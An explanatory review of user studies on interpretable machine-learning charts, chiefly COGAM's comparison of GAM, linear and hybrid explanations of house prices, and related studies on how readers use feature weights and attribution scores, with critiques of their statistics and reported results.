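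Bo and colleagues did not include COGAM or any other GAM in these comparisons, so we can't tell from their study which approach works better. They suggest combining the two by starting with smooth curves and gradually allowing more bends. COGAM's range of models would not be enough for this, because the search refits every candidate and a feature's slope can change from one model to the next. A reader moving to a more detailed chart might have to unlearn part of the simpler one. A penalty on changes, like the one in Incremental XAI, could keep successive charts consistent.

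## What readers remembered and what they could work out

In their main test on readers, Abdul and colleagues compared one hybrid from the Boston results with a sparse linear model and a full GAM. They deliberately chose a favorable hybrid, one with about the GAM's accuracy and the linear model's estimated load. They expected the GAM to take the most effort to read and readers of the linear model to understand the predictions least well.

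Each participant saw only one of the three charts. This kept people from carrying knowledge from one chart to the next, but it also meant they couldn't compare charts.

### What participants did

Participants first took a chart-reading test, which most failed. Those who passed did two short memory tests, one with digit strings and one with grid patterns. They then memorized their chart while the survey timed them, as in the earlier timing study, and rated their mental effort on a seven-point scale.

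Next, readers reproduced the chart from memory, drawing a line on empty axes for a curve and setting the weight with a slider for a lollipop. They then matched feature names to unlabelled curves and bars. The drawing came first because seeing the shapes again would have helped readers draw them.

Finally, participants saw the chart again and answered counterfactual questions, such as how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another. They no longer had to remember anything, but they had to work out the answers.

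To avoid tiring people, Abdul and colleagues asked about only four features. Two were the same for everyone, and the survey picked the other two at random, one with a curved graph and one with a straight graph if both kinds were shown. GAM readers therefore studied 12 graphs and answered questions about four of them.

### Turning a drawing into a score

A drawn curve and a slider setting are hard to compare directly, so Abdul and colleagues treated each reader's memory as a model that could make predictions. Their software fitted a smooth curve through the drawing, or used the remembered weight as the slope of a straight line. It then calculated how much the remembered feature would add to the price of each house in the held-out data, and how much the original feature would add. The recall reconstruction score is the R² between the two sets of amounts:

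score = 1 − Σ (original − remembered)² / Σ (original − average original)²

In the running example, the living-area curve adds $80,000, $110,000 and $260,000 for houses of 100, 150 and 250 square metres. Suppose one reader draws a curve that gives $90,000, $120,000 and $230,000. The score is 0.94 because the squared errors are small compared with the spread of the original amounts. A second reader remembers only a straight line from $80,000 to $260,000. That line gives $140,000 for the middle house, and the score is 0.95.

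The second reader missed the bend. If asked what happens when a house grows from 100 to 150 square metres, they would answer $60,000 instead of $30,000. So a reader with a good recall score has remembered the overall relationship but may still be wrong about a particular change.

The score also measures only how well readers remembered the chart they saw, so someone who perfectly remembers a poor model of house prices gets a perfect score. Abdul and colleagues defined a second score that compares the remembered model with real prices, but they report no figures for it in their written results.

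### The results

| Measure | Result | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | GAM slowest; no difference found between the hybrid and the linear model | .0043 |
| Recall reconstruction score | GAM lowest; no difference found between the hybrid and the linear model | below .0001 |
| Counterfactual error | Linear model highest, hybrid in the middle, GAM lowest | below .0001 |
| Self-rated mental effort | No difference found; average 5.77 out of 7 | – |
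| Recognition of shapes and bars | No difference found; average 3.16 out of 4 | – |

Abdul and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of .005 for comparisons between charts, and the reading-time result only just met it. Their text ranks the groups by reading time but doesn't give the number of seconds the hybrid saved. The recall result is much clearer. One participant found some curves hard to remember because they looked like random noise, and recalled no trend in the student-teacher ratio curve.

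The ratings of mental effort do not support the claim that the hybrid is easier to read. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people found every chart demanding, so the ratings had little room to rise, and that people had no other chart to compare theirs with. The second explanation fits the results of Kruschel and colleagues, whose participants each rated 32 graphs and gave clearly different ratings to simple and jagged ones. But those were single graphs, and people may not notice the same differences in a whole display.

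### Why the most memorable charts were harder to use

The GAM chart was the hardest to remember but the best for working out the effect of a change. The linear model's chart was easier to remember, but readers made the largest counterfactual errors with it. This complicates a claim in the paper's conclusion: "Explanations with lower cognitive load help users form more accurate mental models."

The recall scores support that claim if a mental model is what a reader can reproduce from memory, but the counterfactual answers count against it if a mental model is what a reader can use. Lim seemed to favor the second meaning when he told NUS Computing in 2020 that applying an explanation to new cases "reflects a deeper level of understanding." The same article reports that people read the hybrid faster than the GAM and remembered it better, but omits that they did worse on counterfactual questions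 with it.

The three charts also differed in their number of curves and their mix of lines and bars, so the experiment can't show that lower load caused the better recall.

Participants' comments suggest that arithmetic was the main difficulty with lollipops. One hybrid reader complained that the multipliers left "a large portion of the math" to the reader. Suppose a reader wants to know how much the price changes when a house goes from 1.75 to 3 bathrooms. With a lollipop at $17,000, the reader has to subtract 1.75 from 3 and multiply by $17,000 to get $21,250. With a line graph of the same relationship, the reader finds the heights at 1.75 and 3, about $30,000 and $51,000, and subtracts the first from the second.

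Negative weights add another step. If each extra kilometre from a school lowers the price by $3,000, moving a house two kilometres closer raises it by $6,000, and the reader has to keep track of two minus signs. One participant found it confusing that "increasing" could mean an increase in the negative direction. Several others said line graphs made it easier to see how the price would change.

This suggests that COGAM's use of lollipops has a drawback that its load score doesn't measure. In the timing study, lollipops took less time to study than straight line graphs, but they may make the chart harder to use afterward. Abdul and colleagues may already have the data to check this. Their timing study included charts that showed straight relationships as lollipops and as line graphs, and its participants did the same counterfactual task, but the paper reports no comparison of their answers.

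In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that people avoid multiplying. Some of the students they observed did rough sums and skipped the small terms. Others ignored the size of the weights and looked at whether each value was high or low and whether its weight was positive or negative. In simulations, rough sums were right for 48% of wines and the second approach for 73%. For mushrooms, rough sums did better, with 63% right against 53%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller numbers, which are easier to multiply. A designer might therefore make lollipops more useful by choosing units that keep the numbers small.

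The same study gives some support to COGAM's finding that weights are easy to remember. Participants who learned from weights did not predict significantly worse when the weights were hidden. For those who learned from decision rules, accuracy on the mushrooms fell from 79% to 64% when the rules were hidden. Another possible explanation for the result with weights is that participants weren't using them much even when they could see them.

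### Problems in the published results

COGAM reports 398 participants, but its groups of 130, 131 and 120 people add up to 381, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 17. A typing error would be harmless, but dropouts could have made the GAM group's results look better than they should. That group is the smallest, and people who gave up on its 12 graphs would probably have done worse than those who stayed.

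The results for ease of understanding are contradictory. In the printed inequality, the linear model and the hybrid score equally, and both score higher than the GAM. The surrounding text says that the linear model was surprisingly hard to understand compared with the GAM, and the summary calls it the least easy of the three. A reversed scale can't explain the contradiction, because elsewhere the paper treats high ratings on this question as good.

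The discussion makes sense only if people found the GAM easier than the linear model, so the inequality sign is probably the wrong way round. The same inequality puts the hybrid level with the linear model. If the sign is wrong, the summary's statement that people found the hybrid as easy to understand as the linear model means that they found both harder than the GAM.

Abdul and colleagues also write that the hybrid and the linear model were equal in reading time and recall, but their tests only failed to find a difference. To show that two charts are about equally quick to read, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, say 10% of reading time, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. With about 130 people in each group and a significance threshold of .005, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about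 0.45 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. The caption of the results chart describes the hybrid's load as intermediate, which would be consistent with a small difference that the tests missed.

### Who passed the chart-reading test

Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 398 (21%) passed the chart-reading test. All 1,858 were Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97%, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

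The test was fairly hard. Abdul and colleagues extended an established chart-reading test with questions about comparing several charts and working out counterfactual changes, and required a score of at least 80%. Kruschel and colleagues required a perfect score on the five line-graph questions from the same original test, and 57 of their 83 participants passed.

Abdul and colleagues defend the test as a way to ensure participants had the skills for the tasks. They also say they were designing for early users of AI, who tend to be more comfortable with technology. The test makes the counterfactual result more striking, because people who had already answered similar questions correctly still struggled with lollipop charts. But it also means the study doesn't show developers how the other 79% would cope with any of the three charts.

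Abdul and colleagues similarly conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret model explanations effectively, and that developers need to make explanations simpler for them. They suggest plain text as one option, but warn that it may be less accurate. Their conclusion about lay users is in some tension with their choice of house prices as an everyday subject that ordinary people could reason about.

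### How readers use scores for each feature

If multiplying is the problem, a chart could show the result instead. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied explanations that do this by showing how much each feature of a case pushed an AI system toward one of two answers, such as high-quality or low-quality wine. Some participants saw signed contributions, with bars pointing toward either answer. Others saw importance scores, which keep the contributions that support the AI's answer and set the opposing ones to zero.

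Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted the AI's answers. They then ran an online study with 335 participants, after excluding 165 who failed questions about the interface. Each case had five features. Participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for new cases, with the explanation on screen for half of them.

Students who saw signed contributions all added them up, at least roughly. Those who saw importance scores used more varied strategies. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of each strategy to estimate how common it was in the online study.

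| Strategy with importance scores | What the reader does | Share of sessions, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Guesses which answer each feature supports, then adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Sensitive-features categorization | Ignores the scores and relies on features that seemed useful in earlier cases | 22–35% |
| Salient-features categorization | Picks the features with the highest scores and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
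| Importance categorization | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the features' values | 3–7% |

The strategies that rely on earlier cases use a simple model of memory. The strength of each remembered case is

strength = e^(−αd) / √t

Here d is how much the remembered case differs from the new one, α is how strongly the simulated reader favors close matches, and t is the time since the reader saw the remembered case. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the reader forgets cases whose strength has fallen too low. The probability of each answer is its share of the total strength.

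Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the strategies to each participant's answers and chose the one that matched best. In the second-row sessions, the answers therefore looked as if the reader had ignored the scores, but nobody observed this directly, and each match depends on only 18 answers. Still, one student in the earlier study described giving up on the importance scores because they sometimes led to wrong predictions. This analysis excludes the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like random guesses.

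Signed contributions helped people most while they could see them:

| Correct predictions | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions on screen | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Same participants, from memory | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance scores on screen | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Same participants, from memory | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never saw an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

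The gap between using an explanation and remembering it was even larger in the forest results than in COGAM's. With signed contributions on screen, people predicted almost every answer correctly, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' tests support lasting learning in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data, although the researchers describe it as a general trend across their datasets.

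They also used simulated readers to test the effect of increasing the number of features in a case from one to nine. Without an explanation, the simulated readers made fewer correct predictions as features were added. Importance scores reduced this decline, and with signed contributions, predictions improved as features were added. COGAM's formula counts every extra feature as added load, so if people behaved like the simulated readers, a chart with a higher load score could be more useful.

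Bin Rawshan and colleagues present this result as a hypothesis for future studies with people. The model fits data from cases with five features, and its formula for adding contributions has no term for the extra effort or mistakes that more bars might cause. The simulated readers only predicted the AI's answers and did not answer counterfactual questions or read the curves of a GAM.
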